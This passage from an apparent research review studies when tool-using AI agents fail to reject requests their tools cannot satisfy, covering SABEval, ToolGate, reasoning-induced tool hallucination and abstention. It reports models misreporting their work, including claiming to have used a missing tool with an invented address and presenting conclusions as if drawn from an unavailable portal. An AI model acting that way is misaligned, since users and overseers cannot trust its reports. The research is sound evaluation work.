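Here *x* is the prompt, including the tool list, and *y*ᵢ is the *i*-th token of the call. If one token had probability 0.5 and all the others had probability 1, the score would be about 0.69. The application can compute the score before running the call and withhold any call whose score is above a threshold.

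One test of whether the score flags calls that the model shouldn't have made at all mixed ordinary BFCL tasks with calls that eight small models had made on irrelevance items. Each model had made between 37 and 215 such calls on 240 items. The score reached an AUROC of 0.81 when the ordinary tasks were simple and 0.78 when they were varied. Counting only the tokens that carry a real choice, such as a function name or a value, raised these to 0.82 and 0.80. Sampling ten answers and measuring how much they differed did no better. The average token in a function call has a probability of 0.97, so most samples are the same call.

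An AUROC of 0.80 is much weaker than one of 0.95. Suppose the scores of right and wrong calls follow two bell curves of equal width. To catch 90% of the wrong calls, the application would have to withhold about 54% of the right ones at an AUROC of 0.80, but only about 15% at 0.95. Ye and colleagues found that withholding the most uncertain 30% of calls raised accuracy by roughly ten points on the mixes with irrelevance items. That gain is useful for payments, but 30% is a lot of calls to withhold when the application is only looking up orders.

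The shop can set the threshold by cost. If *p* is the probability that a call is right, *c* the cost of a wrong call and *d* the cost of needlessly passing a case to a person, the application should withhold the call when (1 − *p*)*c* > *pd*. With *c* at 60 euros and *d* at 3 euros, it should withhold any transfer with *p* below about 95%. This requires scores that match real success rates, and the summed score tends to understate the chance that a call is right, so the shop would first have to rescale it on past calls. Rescaling doesn't change how the calls rank against one another.

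Rescaling therefore cannot help when the model assigns high confidence to a wrong call. If the model treats a refund as an ordinary payment, it may generate `transfer_funds`, the amount and the account number, all with high confidence.

### Similarity thresholds in tool retrieval

An agent with thousands of tools can't easily read every description, so many systems first search for the most relevant tools. An embedding model turns the request and each tool's description into vectors, and the system compares them by cosine similarity, which is higher when the vectors point in more similar directions. A developer could reject any request whose best match scores below a threshold. This check doesn't depend on the backbone model, and its score measures how closely the text of the request resembles the tool's description.

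Resemblance doesn't show whether a tool can do the job. The scores below are invented, for the shop with `get_order` and `transfer_funds`:

| Customer's message | Closest tool | Similarity | Can the tools satisfy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Transfer my 20-euro raffle prize to my bank account" | `transfer_funds` | 0.84 | Yes |
| "Please refund the 60 euros I paid for the lamp" | `transfer_funds` | 0.71 | No |
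| "I won your raffle, so where's my twenty?" | `transfer_funds` | 0.46 | Yes |
| "Will it rain in Lisbon tomorrow?" | `get_order` | 0.09 | No |

A threshold of 0.3 rejects the weather question but accepts the refund request. A threshold of 0.75 rejects the refund request, but also rejects the unusually worded prize request. No single threshold gets all four requests right, because it would have to be above 0.71 to reject the refund request and no higher than 0.46 to accept the unusually worded prize request. A separate threshold for each tool doesn't help, because the refund request and both prize requests match the same tool. Rewriting the description of `transfer_funds` to say that it doesn't handle refunds could even raise the refund request's score, since the description would then contain the word "refunds".

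The hardest distractors (misleading tools) in the *ToolMATH* benchmark (2026) are the 100 tools whose descriptions are most similar to those of the correct tools. If the developer removed the correct tools, many of these distractors would probably still pass a similarity threshold.

Evaluations of retrieval can also leave out the cases that matter for rejection. *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway* (2026) tests a company's tool search on 49 queries, excludes from scoring the four for which the catalogue had no tool, and finds a relevant tool among the top five results for 95.6% of the rest. When the catalogue had no dedicated tool but had something similar, the search returned the closest one and the evaluation counted a partial match. The search also returned a Microsoft Teams tool for a request to send a Slack message. This was correct because the company uses Teams,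 but the similarity score can't establish that fact. The same match would be wrong for a user who had to reach a client on Slack.

A search can also miss tools that exist. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-of-Skills*, built a search over libraries of skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts for agents. They argue that a search may find a high-level solver but miss a file converter that the task also needs, because the converter hardly resembles the request. Their system therefore follows links from each matched skill to the skills it depends on. In a controlled test on a library of 200 skills, it retrieved on average 57.5% of the needed skills that were in the library, compared with 54.2% for a search without the links. An application that rejected a request whenever its search missed a needed skill would reject many requests that the library could satisfy.

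Graph-of-Skills has a status for finding no match, but it doesn't lead to a rejection. Under its instructions, the agent acknowledges that it found no relevant skill, then proceeds without claiming to have used one. This makes sense for skills, because an agent that can write and run code may manage without a ready-made script. If the shop's agent followed the same instructions, it would acknowledge that it had found no refund tool but might still transfer the money.

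### Contracts on tool calls

A contract states what must be true before a tool runs and what must be true of its result. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ToolGate*, borrow the notation of Hoare logic, a system for proving that programs are correct:

{*P*} *t* {*Q*}

ToolGate runs a tool only if its precondition holds, and accepts the result only if its postcondition holds. It checks both against a store of facts that it has already verified. For `transfer_funds`, the precondition might require a known amount and recipient, and the postcondition might require a confirmation number from the bank. If the result fails the postcondition, ToolGate discards it and leaves the store unchanged.

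On MCP-Universe, a benchmark of tasks with real-world tools, these checks rejected 29.4% of calls.

| When the check ran | Cause of the rejection | Share of all calls |
|---|---|---|
| Before the call | Invented value, such as a false ID | 8.4% |
| Before the call | Wrong format or input type | 5.1% |
| Before the call | A required earlier step was missing | 4.1% |
| After the call | Empty result | 6.3% |
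| After the call | Result broke a condition on its meaning | 3.7% |
| After the call | Result conflicted with the stored facts | 1.8% |

Only the first three causes, which account for 17.6% of calls, kept a tool from running. In the other 11.8%, ToolGate discarded the result after the tool had run. This protects the rest of the task from a bad search result, but it doesn't reverse the 60-euro payment once the bank has confirmed it.

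With GPT-5.2, using both checks raised the average success rate on MCP-Universe from 37.6% to 57.0%. The rate was 52.5% without preconditions and 46.2% without postconditions. These figures suggest that the checks mostly reject bad calls, although they don't show how many good ones are rejected too.

The six causes don't include the tool being unable to achieve the user's goal. The customer's order shows a payment of 60 euros, and the customer can supply an account number, so *P* holds. The bank confirms the transfer, so *Q* holds too. The call satisfies its contract, but the order still hasn't been refunded.

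Preconditions can even push an agent towards the wrong tool. After ToolGate ranks the candidate tools, it removes those whose preconditions fail and rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1:

*p*\*(*t*) = *p*(*t*) · **1**[*P*ₜ holds] / Σ *p*(*t*′) · **1**[*P*ₜ′ holds]

The symbol **1**[…] equals 1 if the condition is true and 0 if it is false. Suppose the shop's agent assigns probability 0.9 to the refund tool and 0.1 to `transfer_funds`, but the customer hasn't given the order number that the refund tool requires. The filter removes the refund tool, and the probability of `transfer_funds` rises to 1, although the right response is to ask for the number. If no tool passes the filter, the denominator is zero and the formula is undefined. That would be a natural point to reject the request.

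### Who makes the decisive judgement

Several of these designs move the judgement but still leave it to a language model. In Toolken+, the same model that proposed the tool ranks the Reject option. Probes and confidence scores use numbers the backbone model computed. Planner and executor designs have one model work out the steps before another acts. A contract could stop the lamp transfer with the precondition "this payment is not a refund", but something has to read the customer's message to check that.

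If a second model checks whether requests can be satisfied, its mistakes may coincide with those of the first. Suppose the backbone model and the checker each miss 20% of unsatisfiable requests. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% get past both, but if they miss the same requests, 20% do and the checker adds nothing. Using the same model for both jobs makes this overlap more likely.

Supporters of a separate mechanism reply that a narrow, fixed question is easier to calibrate than an agent's open choice of what to do next. The shop could have a small model sort each message into "refund", "order status", "prize payment" or "other", and ordinary code would then check whether the tools support that category. Because the question is fixed and has only four possible answers, the developer can measure the error rate for each answer on labelled messages and send doubtful messages to a person.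 The shop can also keep the sorting model when it replaces the backbone model.

The evidence for this reply is mixed. A fixed question makes errors easier to measure, but it doesn't by itself make them rare. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o judge whether each tool suited the task and whether its inputs came from the user, and its judgements were 92.7% accurate against human assessment. But when Choo and colleagues asked the models their three fixed questions in words, with four worked examples, the models did much worse than the probes.

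Errors also add up when a check runs before every call. If a check wrongly blocked 7.3% of valid calls, independently each time, a valid task with ten calls would run uninterrupted only 47% of the time. Classifying the request once at the start avoids this, but it can't use what the agent learns later. A fixed list also rules out workarounds that combine other tools. A narrow check therefore seems best suited to actions that the developer can list in advance and the agent can't undo, such as payments.

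## Whether models check what a tool does or only whether the request fits its inputs

A contract on `transfer_funds` lets the lamp payment through because the request includes a valid amount and account number. Language models seem prone to the same mistake. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?* that models often call a tool that can't serve the user's goal if the details in the request fit the tool's inputs. They call this structural alignment bias. In one of their examples, an agent receives a refund request but has only a tool for transferring funds.

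In their main example, a user asks whether *Spider-Man: Miles Morales* is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation Store. The agent has one tool, `check_nintendo_switch_game_on_sale`, which takes a `game_title` and a `region`. The request supplies both, so the model calls the tool, although the tool can only check Nintendo's store.

More formally, let *A* be the set of details in the request and *P* the set of the tool's parameters. Structural alignment holds when

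*A* ≅ *P*

which means that each detail can fill exactly one parameter and each parameter receives exactly one detail. The definition leaves out what the tool does, so a tool can match a request perfectly and still be useless for it. "PlayStation" doesn't count as a detail here because it belongs to the goal. That depends on how the developer designed the tool. If the same developer had written one general tool with a `platform` parameter, "PlayStation" would be one more value to fill in, and the request would be satisfiable.

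### Randomly paired test items

The easiest way to make an unsatisfiable test item is to pair a request with a random tool, such as a request for a lasagne recipe with a flight timetable tool. The tool has the wrong function, but the request also contains nothing to put in its airport fields. A model that checked only the inputs would decline, and so would a model that understood what the tool does, so the item doesn't distinguish between them.

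Liu, Lin and colleagues built a dataset, SABEval, in which the function is wrong but the inputs always fit:

1. They took tools from BFCL and from ACEBench, another tool-use benchmark, and replaced the thing each tool deals with by a placeholder. The Nintendo tool became a template for checking sales on any game platform.
2. They filled the placeholder with alternatives that exclude one another but make sense with the same parameters, such as Nintendo Switch, PlayStation and Xbox.
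3. GPT-4o wrote requests for each of the resulting tools. Every request had to name the alternative and give a value for every parameter.
4. They paired each request with a sibling tool from the same template, so that a PlayStation request came with the Nintendo tool.

The 101 templates, with ten pairings per template and five requests per pairing, gave 5,050 items. None of them has a valid tool, so every call is an error, and a model's false continue rate is the share of items on which it makes a call. The team counted a call whenever the model's most likely first token was the one that opens a tool call. Any other first token counted as correct, so a model that made up a price instead of calling a tool would have passed.

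| Model | Wrong calls, random tool | Wrong calls, SABEval | Wrong calls, four more parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.16% | 40.04% | 89.76% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.04% | 34.26% | 83.05% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.04% | 41.86% | 90.44% |
| ToolACE-2.5-8B | 0.12% | 40.67% | 71.47% |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 0.00% | 10.51% | 39.98% |

The last column comes from an extended version of the dataset. GPT-4o added up to four plausible parameters to each template, and new requests included values for them. Error rates rose for all five models as the number of parameters grew.

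Liu, Lin and colleagues don't settle whether the bias comes from a model's general training or from its training on tools. But the later training probably matters a good deal, because ToolACE-2.5-8B and Watt-Tool-8B both started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and in the table one makes about four times as many wrong calls as the other. Kovalenko and Redchych offer a plausible explanation. In the training mix that weakened their model's irrelevance detection, every one of the 14,999 public examples contained a tool call, and the model never saw a request that matched a tool's topic but not its function.

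BFCL only partly fits Liu, Lin and colleagues' description of it as a benchmark that typically pairs requests and tools at random. It does contain items like the lasagne one, and Ross and colleagues had already complained that its irrelevant tools are often largely unrelated to the question. But in another item the user asks for the freezing point of water at a given pressure, and the tool offered finds boiling points from a substance and a pressure, so the request fits its inputs exactly. The error rates also show that BFCL is harder than random pairing. Kovalenko and Redchych tested a later release of Qwen3-4B before any fine-tuning, and it made a call on 27 of the 240 irrelevance items, or 11%. The earlier Qwen3-4B made one on 0.16% of the random pairs. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports an average error of 19.8% for top-tier models on BFCL irrelevance and up to 37.5% for open-source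 ones.

BFCL's irrelevance score is therefore an average over easy and hard items, so a model can score well and still misjudge close mismatches. In Ross and colleagues' tests, xLAM-7B scored 79.8% on BFCL irrelevance but 42.7% on When2Call, where the tool and the request share a subject. Part of that gap arises because When2Call also requires the model to pick the right reply when it doesn't make a call.

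### Editing the tool and keeping the request

The rise in errors with more parameters doesn't prove that the match causes the calls, because the requests also became longer and more detailed. Liu, Lin and colleagues therefore kept each request fixed and edited only the tool's parameters. They used the version of the dataset with one extra parameter per template and tried three edits:

- They added a parameter that the request gives no value for, such as `include_dlc`, which asks whether to include downloadable extras.
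- They removed a parameter, such as `region`, so that "Canadian" had nowhere to go.
- They swapped one parameter for another, which left one detail without a place and one parameter without a value.

| Model | Wrong calls, unedited | Parameter added | Parameter removed | Parameter swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.4% | 52.9% | 33.8% | 32.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.4% | 46.2% | 26.1% | 23.2% |
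| Qwen3-14B | 60.4% | 50.2% | 35.3% | 29.9% |
| ToolACE-2.5-8B | 54.7% | 30.1% | 35.5% | 28.4% |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 18.5% | 2.7% | 8.2% | 3.2% |

These edits changed only the parameters, and the Nintendo tool is still useless for a PlayStation question. A model that decided by the tool's function would make the same decision each time. But every edit reduced every model's wrong calls, so the parameters must have caused the difference.

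Removing a parameter is the most convincing of the edits. All parameters in SABEval are required, so when one is added or swapped, the model lacks a value it needs and may decline to call the tool for that good reason. When one is removed, the model can still fill in the whole call, though one detail of the request no longer has a matching parameter. Wrong calls still fell by 35% to 56%, depending on the model.

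A clean match between a request and a tool's inputs makes a wrong call more likely, but models also make wrong calls without one. Even after a swap, four of the five models called the wrong tool on 23% to 32% of items, compared with almost none when the tool was random. The remaining parameters still fitted, and the tool's subject was still nearly right. Kovalenko and Redchych describe failures in which the inputs didn't fit at all. Their fine-tuned model tended to call the function closest in topic and make up whatever the request didn't supply. Asked for the dominant genetic trait of a lion, it called a tool that looks up how common a gene variant is, and gave "Lion" as the variant's ID.

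Liu, Lin and colleagues tested whether textual similarity alone could explain these results, since a request that fits a tool's parameters also shares more words and ideas with it. They moved values out of the parameters and into the tool's description. For example, a user wants hiking shoes for men who overpronate, and the original tool recommends sandals by foot condition and gender. The edited tool recommends "male sandals" and takes only the foot condition. After four such moves, the average similarity between request and tool, measured with an embedding model, rose from 52 to 63 on a scale of 100. Qwen3-4B's rate of wrong calls fell from 89.8% to 65.1%, and the other models' rates fell too. Because more similar text went with fewer wrong calls, a similarity threshold in tool retrieval would be a poor guide to which tools a model is likely to misuse.

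### Two pathways that compete

The experiments so far examine only the model's inputs and outputs. Liu, Lin and colleagues also studied its attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one stretch of text to another, for example from the tool's description to the user's question. An attention weight sets how strongly a head does this between two given places in the text. The team wanted to know which weights push a model towards calling the tool and which push it towards refusing.

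They first put the decision into one number:

*m* = log *P*(call) − log *P*(refusal)

*P*(call) is the probability of the token that opens a tool call, and *P*(refusal) is the probability of the likeliest first word of a refusal, such as "I" or "The". A positive *m* means that the model leans towards the call. The importance of an attention weight *α* is the amount by which *m* changes if that weight is set to zero:

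*I*(*α*) = *m* − *m*(with *α* = 0) ≈ *α* · ∂*m*/∂*α*

The approximation on the right makes the method practical because one forward and one backward pass give an estimate for every weight.

A weight can score as important for reasons unrelated to the decision to call a tool, such as helping the model read the text. The team filtered out such weights by comparing items, which is why the method is called contrastive attention attribution. To find the weights that match details to parameters, they took items on which the model wrongly called a tool and compared them with versions in which swapping a parameter stopped the call. To find the weights that check the tool's function, they reversed the sign of *m* and compared items on which the model correctly made no call with versions that offered the right tool, which the model did call. In each case they scaled the importance scores to a common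 range, subtracted one set from the other and kept the weights with the largest differences, 23 of them in Qwen3-8B.

This gave two groups of weights, a matching pathway and a checking pathway. When a model made a wrong call, its matching pathway was stronger and its checking pathway weaker than when it made no call. Before any changes to the weights, Qwen3-8B made wrong calls on 53% of 500 test items. That fell to 6% when the team multiplied the checking weights by 1.5, and to 21% when they halved the matching weights instead. With the checking weights set to zero, the model called the wrong tool almost every time.

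The models therefore do check what a tool does, at least to some extent, but a good fit between the request and the tool's inputs often outweighs that check. Leaving rejection to the model is thus more promising than the raw error rates suggest, because it is easier to strengthen an ability than to create one. The labels "checking" and "matching" should be read with some caution, since they describe how the researchers picked the weights, and the same heads may have other functions.

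### Rebalancing, prompting and fine-tuning

The scaling experiment suggests a fix, moderately turning the checking pathway up and the matching pathway down. Liu, Lin and colleagues chose the two scaling factors for each model on a separate set of items, to minimise the sum of two errors, calling the wrong tool and failing to call the right one. They then tested the fix on templates they had not used to find the pathways or choose the factors. For comparison, they added a sentence to the system prompt telling the model to point out when no tool could be used.

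The table below averages wrong calls over the five versions of SABEval, which range from the original to one with four extra parameters. The last two columns show accuracy before and after rebalancing on ordinary ACEBench tasks, which need one call or several at once.

| Model | Wrong calls, no fix | With prompt | Rebalanced | One call | Several calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.8% | 54.4% | 21.3% | 65 → 63 | 60 → 61 |
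| Qwen3-8B | 61.3% | 45.4% | 7.6% | 71 → 67 | 62 → 66 |
| Qwen3-14B | 70.1% | 44.7% | 11.8% | 68 → 68 | 62 → 63 |
| ToolACE-2.5-8B | 57.5% | 58.2% | 6.6% | 90 → 89 | 81 → 79 |
| Watt-Tool-8B | 23.7% | 22.8% | 6.4% | 84 → 83 | 76 → 75 |

Rebalancing cut wrong calls by 45.6 percentage points on average, compared with 11.2 for the prompt, which had almost no effect on the two Llama-based models. Accuracy on ordinary tool use barely fell after rebalancing, whereas it would have fallen noticeably if rebalancing had simply made models reluctant to call tools. The smallest model, Qwen3-4B, still made wrong calls on 36% of the hardest items, those with four extra parameters.

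Rebalancing is hard to place in the debate between model and mechanism. The developer imposes it from outside and the model can't undo it, but the model still decides whether to call the tool, so nothing stops the call if the adjusted judgement is wrong. Like a probe, it requires access to the model's internals.

Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on SABEval's own training items reduced wrong calls to between 1.4% and 4.4% of the test items, depending on the version, compared with 4.3% to 11.1% after rebalancing. But the training and test items were constructed the same way, so the model may have learned only SABEval's particular cue, as happened with one of Kovalenko and Redchych's models. The comparison also doesn't cover the fine-tuned model's ordinary tool use.

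Developers who write their own system prompts may increase wrong calls by adding an example of a correct refusal. When Liu, Lin and colleagues put one worked example in the prompt, complete with the tool's definition, Qwen3-8B's rate of wrong calls on the original dataset rose from 30.4% to 63.7%. When they described the same example in a sentence instead, the rate was 30.5%. The researchers suspect that another complete tool definition strengthens the format's influence on the model.

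### How far the result reaches

The main experiments cover models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, each with one tool and a single user message. Most agents that companies deploy use larger models and more tools, and run over many turns.

Size didn't help within the Qwen3 family. Qwen3-32B made wrong calls on 62.2% of the items with one extra parameter, slightly more than any of the smaller models in the family. Ross and colleagues found a similar pattern in the older Qwen 2.5 models, which scored 48.9%, 50.9% and 49.2% on When2Call at 3, 7 and 72 billion parameters. Letting the Qwen3 models write out their reasoning before answering did help. On a small subset of items, Qwen3-8B's wrong calls fell from 47.2% to 30.8% and Qwen3-14B's from 50.8% to 29.2%.

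Nobody appears to have published SABEval results for a frontier model. In the nearest test, *Diagnosing Tool-Selection Reasoning in LLM Agents with Canary Tools*, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) planted decoys among an agent's real tools in 120 tasks. One kind of decoy takes exactly the same inputs as the real tool but is described as returning old, stored data. Six hosted models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, called this decoy in an average of 2.1% of the tasks that contained it, compared with 14.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and 11.7% for Qwen3-8B. Another kind requires an input the agent can't supply, such as an access key. The hosted models called it in 0.8% of tasks, and the two small models in 24.5% and 29.2%.

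These numbers suggest that strong models read descriptions more carefully and that the bias may be much weaker in them. They don't conclusively show this, because the right tool was always on the list, and a decoy is easier to reject when a better tool is available. Surface cues also still influenced the hosted models, which called decoys with boastful descriptions, such as "research-grade", in 21.6% of tasks. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues removed the tool for reading applications from a university's financial-aid portal, both Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-4o used other tools and reported their conclusions as if they came from the portal.

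### What to test and what to check

Developers who want to leave rejection to the model need evidence that it rejects well, and randomly paired items can't provide that. Qwen3-8B appears 99.96% reliable on those items. Developers can get a more realistic estimate by applying SABEval's method to their agent's own tools. For the shop, they would write requests that name an amount and a recipient but require something other than a plain transfer, such as a refund, a chargeback or store credit, then count how often the model calls `transfer_funds`.

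A separate mechanism that only validates arguments would approve any correctly filled-in SABEval call, because the dataset is built so that every parameter has a legitimate value. These are exactly the calls the model is most prone to make. To catch them, the mechanism would have to compare what the tool does with what the user wants, and the models fail at that comparison.

Developers can sometimes build that comparison into the tool as a required parameter. The shop could give `transfer_funds` a `purpose` parameter that accepts only "prize" or "supplier invoice". A call that gave the true purpose of a refund would then fail validation. The experiment with added parameters suggests that this would also make some models less likely to attempt the call, though the Qwen3 models improved by only 7 to 10 points. A model could still enter "prize" to complete the call, so the shop would need to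 check the purpose against its own records, for instance by looking the customer up in the list of raffle winners.

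## Whether more reasoning improves or worsens rejection

To notice that `transfer_funds` can't issue a refund, an agent has to work out what a refund involves and compare that with what the tool does. If rejection depends on this kind of reasoning, models that reason better should reject better, and the problem should shrink as models improve. Liu, Lin and colleagues found some support for this in Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, which made fewer wrong calls when they wrote out their reasoning. But *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a model to reason can make it far more likely to invent a tool or misuse an unsuitable one.

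### SimpleToolHalluBench

Yin and colleagues built a benchmark around 296 tools. ChatGPT-4o wrote two requests for each tool, and human reviewers removed any that a model could answer even partly from memory. The right tool is always missing, in one of two ways:

- In the no-tool condition, the model has no tools at all, but the request names one. For example, a user asks the model to use `get_restaurant_address` to find a restaurant.
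- In the distractor condition, the request describes a job without naming a tool, and the model has one tool that can't do it. For example, a driver wants a new route around road works, and the only tool updates the calibration of the car's sensors.

A second model, DeepSeek-R1, judges each response. It counts a response as a hallucination if the tested model claims to have the missing tool, calls the distractor, invents a tool, or answers the request directly. The tested model passes if it says it lacks the tool. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed the restaurant request by saying it had used the tool and giving the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

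### Training with and without a reasoning step

In the central experiment, Yin and colleagues trained that same model by reinforcement learning on SynTool, a synthetic set of tasks that each require several tools. They did two separate runs with the same data, reward function and settings. In one run the model called tools directly, and in the other it had to write out its reasoning first.

| Model | Hallucinates with no tool | Hallucinates with a distractor | Reward on SynTool |
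|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained with reasoning | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |

The training with reasoning made the model much worse at recognising that it had no tools, even though it improved the model's tool use. The model's score on ordinary multi-turn BFCL tasks rose from 13.6 to 23.5, and its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell only from 62.4 to 59.8.

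Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step is the factor most closely associated with the increase in hallucination. However, the model also learned more in the run with reasoning, where the reward rose by 0.23, than in the run without it, where the reward rose by 0.06. Hallucination may increase as a model learns more from tasks that always have a solution, whether or not it reasons. Comparing the two runs at equal reward would help to separate these explanations, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

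The effect also occurs when training involves no tools. When Yin and colleagues trained the model on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, both hallucination rates rose along with its maths accuracy. Asked to change the end date of project timeline TL_001, the maths-trained model called a tool for rerouting vehicles and entered "TL_001" as the route. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports a similar change outside tool use. After reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 8% of unanswerable maths problems, down from 30%.

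Yin and colleagues also looked for a cause inside the model by comparing its activations before and after the maths training, using a similarity score from 0 to 1. The score stayed above 0.9 for maths problems but fell below 0.75 for tool requests in the early and middle layers, which they interpret as damage to the model's handling of tools. But in their appendix, activations for tool tasks and maths problems drifted by similar amounts after the SynTool training, so a drift specific to tools can't explain the largest rise in hallucination.

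### Other ways of adding reasoning

Reinforcement learning isn't the only way to get a reasoning model. A developer can distil one, which means training it on the written reasoning of a stronger model, and some models have a thinking mode that users can switch on or off. In all eight of the pairs that Yin and colleagues tested, the version that reasons hallucinated more:

| Model | What differs | No tool | Distractor |
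|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 62.5% → 96.3% | 99.7% → 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | Thinking switched on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Thinking switched on | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |
| Qwen3-4B (2507) | Separate thinking version | 3.4% → 29.4% | 24.0% → 32.1% |
| Qwen3-235B (2507) | Separate thinking version | 3.7% → 6.1% | 23.3% → 30.7% |
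| DeepSeek 671B | R1 instead of V3 | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Kimi K2 | Separate thinking version | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |

The consistent direction of the effect is hard to dismiss, but its size varies widely. Only the two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off keep the same weights in both conditions, and their effects are mostly small. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B produces four more hallucinations in 296 responses when it has no tools. The exception is its 21-point rise in hallucinations when it has a distractor. The other pairs compare models whose training may differ in more than reasoning.

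### Remedies and their cost

Yin and colleagues tried two separate remedies on the model they had trained with reasoning. One was an instruction not to use any tool that the prompt didn't provide. The other was preference training. When the tool was missing, they ranked honestly admitting this above inventing a call, and when it was present, they ranked a correct call above a needless refusal.

| Version | No tool | Distractor | Reward on SynTool |
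|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| Instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| Preference training | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

The instruction had almost no effect. Preference training helped, but it reduced the model's reward on the tasks it was supposed to do by about a quarter, and the model still hallucinated more than it had before any reinforcement learning.

The paper describes this trade-off as unavoidable, but it tested only one model and one set of preference data, which is too little evidence for that conclusion. Ross and colleagues' preference training improved an 8-billion-parameter model's rejections without reducing its correct calls. That model hadn't first gone through Yin and colleagues' reinforcement learning, so it may have been easier to correct.

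### How much the benchmark shows about agents

The largest increases in hallucination occur in models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The problem persists in much larger models, but Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, hallucinated in only 4.4% of no-tool responses even with reasoning.

Results also depend on what the judge counts as a failure. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B failed 36.2% of Yin and colleagues' distractor items but almost never made a wrong call on Liu, Lin and colleagues' random pairs. The tool was unsuitable in both tests, but Liu, Lin and colleagues counted only tool calls, while Yin and colleagues also counted made-up answers. Yin and colleagues' distractor prompt also tells the model to call functions if needed. The published rates don't show how many of the distractor failures were calls. These differences between the tests may also explain why thinking helped Qwen3-8B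 in one study and hurt it in the other.

Developers need different defences against made-up answers and wrong calls. If the shop's agent tells the customer that it has refunded the 60 euros when it has done nothing, a check before each tool call can't help, because there is no call to block. All failures in the no-tool condition are of this kind, because the application has no function to run. The requests in that condition also name a tool as if it existed, which a lamp shop's customers rarely do.

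Results from other benchmarks are less one-sided. Cheng and colleagues found that reasoning mode made two Qwen3.5 models less likely to continue with infeasible tasks, but made the largest one slightly more likely to do so. A model can evidently reason at length and still reject well. In AgentAbstain, by Liu and colleagues, the reasoning model Gemini 3.1 Pro handled both versions of the task correctly in 96.7% of the pairs with a missing tool.

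### Noticing a problem and acting on it

Research on unanswerable questions can help explain these results because it separates the ability to notice that something is missing from the ability to stop because of it. A hallucination rate combines the two. However, this research concerns questions rather than tools, so a failure means a wrong answer rather than an unwanted payment.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, some of which were made by deleting the background from maths and science problems. It also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from. Reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average, and abstention fell even on maths and science questions. Letting one of the reasoning models, s1.1, reason for longer made its answers to solvable problems more accurate,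 but its abstention stayed the same on one dataset and got worse on another. Varying the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

When the judge also read the models' reasoning, it found more expressions of uncertainty, but the models still went on to give definite answers. An application could scan an agent's reasoning for doubts and block the next call when it finds one, but this would probably also stop many requests that the tools could satisfy. In the same experiment, counting doubts in the reasoning as abstentions lowered precision, especially for s1.1, whose training encourages it to question itself.

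Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, measured the two abilities separately. A judge read each model's reasoning to see whether it had recognised that information was missing. In a manual check of 200 abstentions, every one included such recognition, so the overall rate splits neatly:

P(abstains) = P(detects the gap) · P(abstains | detects the gap)

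| Model | Training | Detects | Abstains | Abstains once it has detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | None added | 45.3% | 18.6% | 41.1% |
| | Plain reinforcement learning | 64.7% | 52.7% | 81.4% |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 88.7% | 88.5% | 99.8% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | None added | 52.9% | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| | Plain reinforcement learning | 69.4% | 63.6% | 91.7% |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.9% | 72.4% | 99.3% |

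Before the added training, both models answered in about 60% of the cases where they had noticed the gap. However, more of the wrong answers came from cases where they hadn't noticed it. The Qwen model wrongly answered 78.9% of the questions, made up of 31.8% where it had noticed the gap and 47.1% where it hadn't.

Judge-Then-Solve trains a model to begin its reasoning with a verdict on whether the question is answerable, and to stop if it isn't. The training almost eliminated cases where a model noticed a gap and answered anyway. But the DeepSeek model then declined 7.6% of answerable questions and the Qwen model 5.3%, whereas neither had declined any before. Like Xu and colleagues' ChangeTools action, the verdict would give an application a clear signal to act on, but only if it is correct.

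The second ability can be surprisingly easy to repair. Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, trained Qwen3-4B on a single question, which asks for the cost of a 36-minute payphone call but omits the rate for the first minutes. They kept a frozen copy of the model and told it to answer if the question was answerable and abstain if it wasn't. The model in training saw only the question. At each token of its response, training moved its probabilities towards those of the instructed copy by reducing

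D = Σᵥ *p*(*v*) · log[*p*(*v*) / *p*₀(*v*)]

where *v* runs over the possible next tokens, *p* is the model's probability for a token and *p*₀ is the copy's. The method needs no correct answers and no labels.

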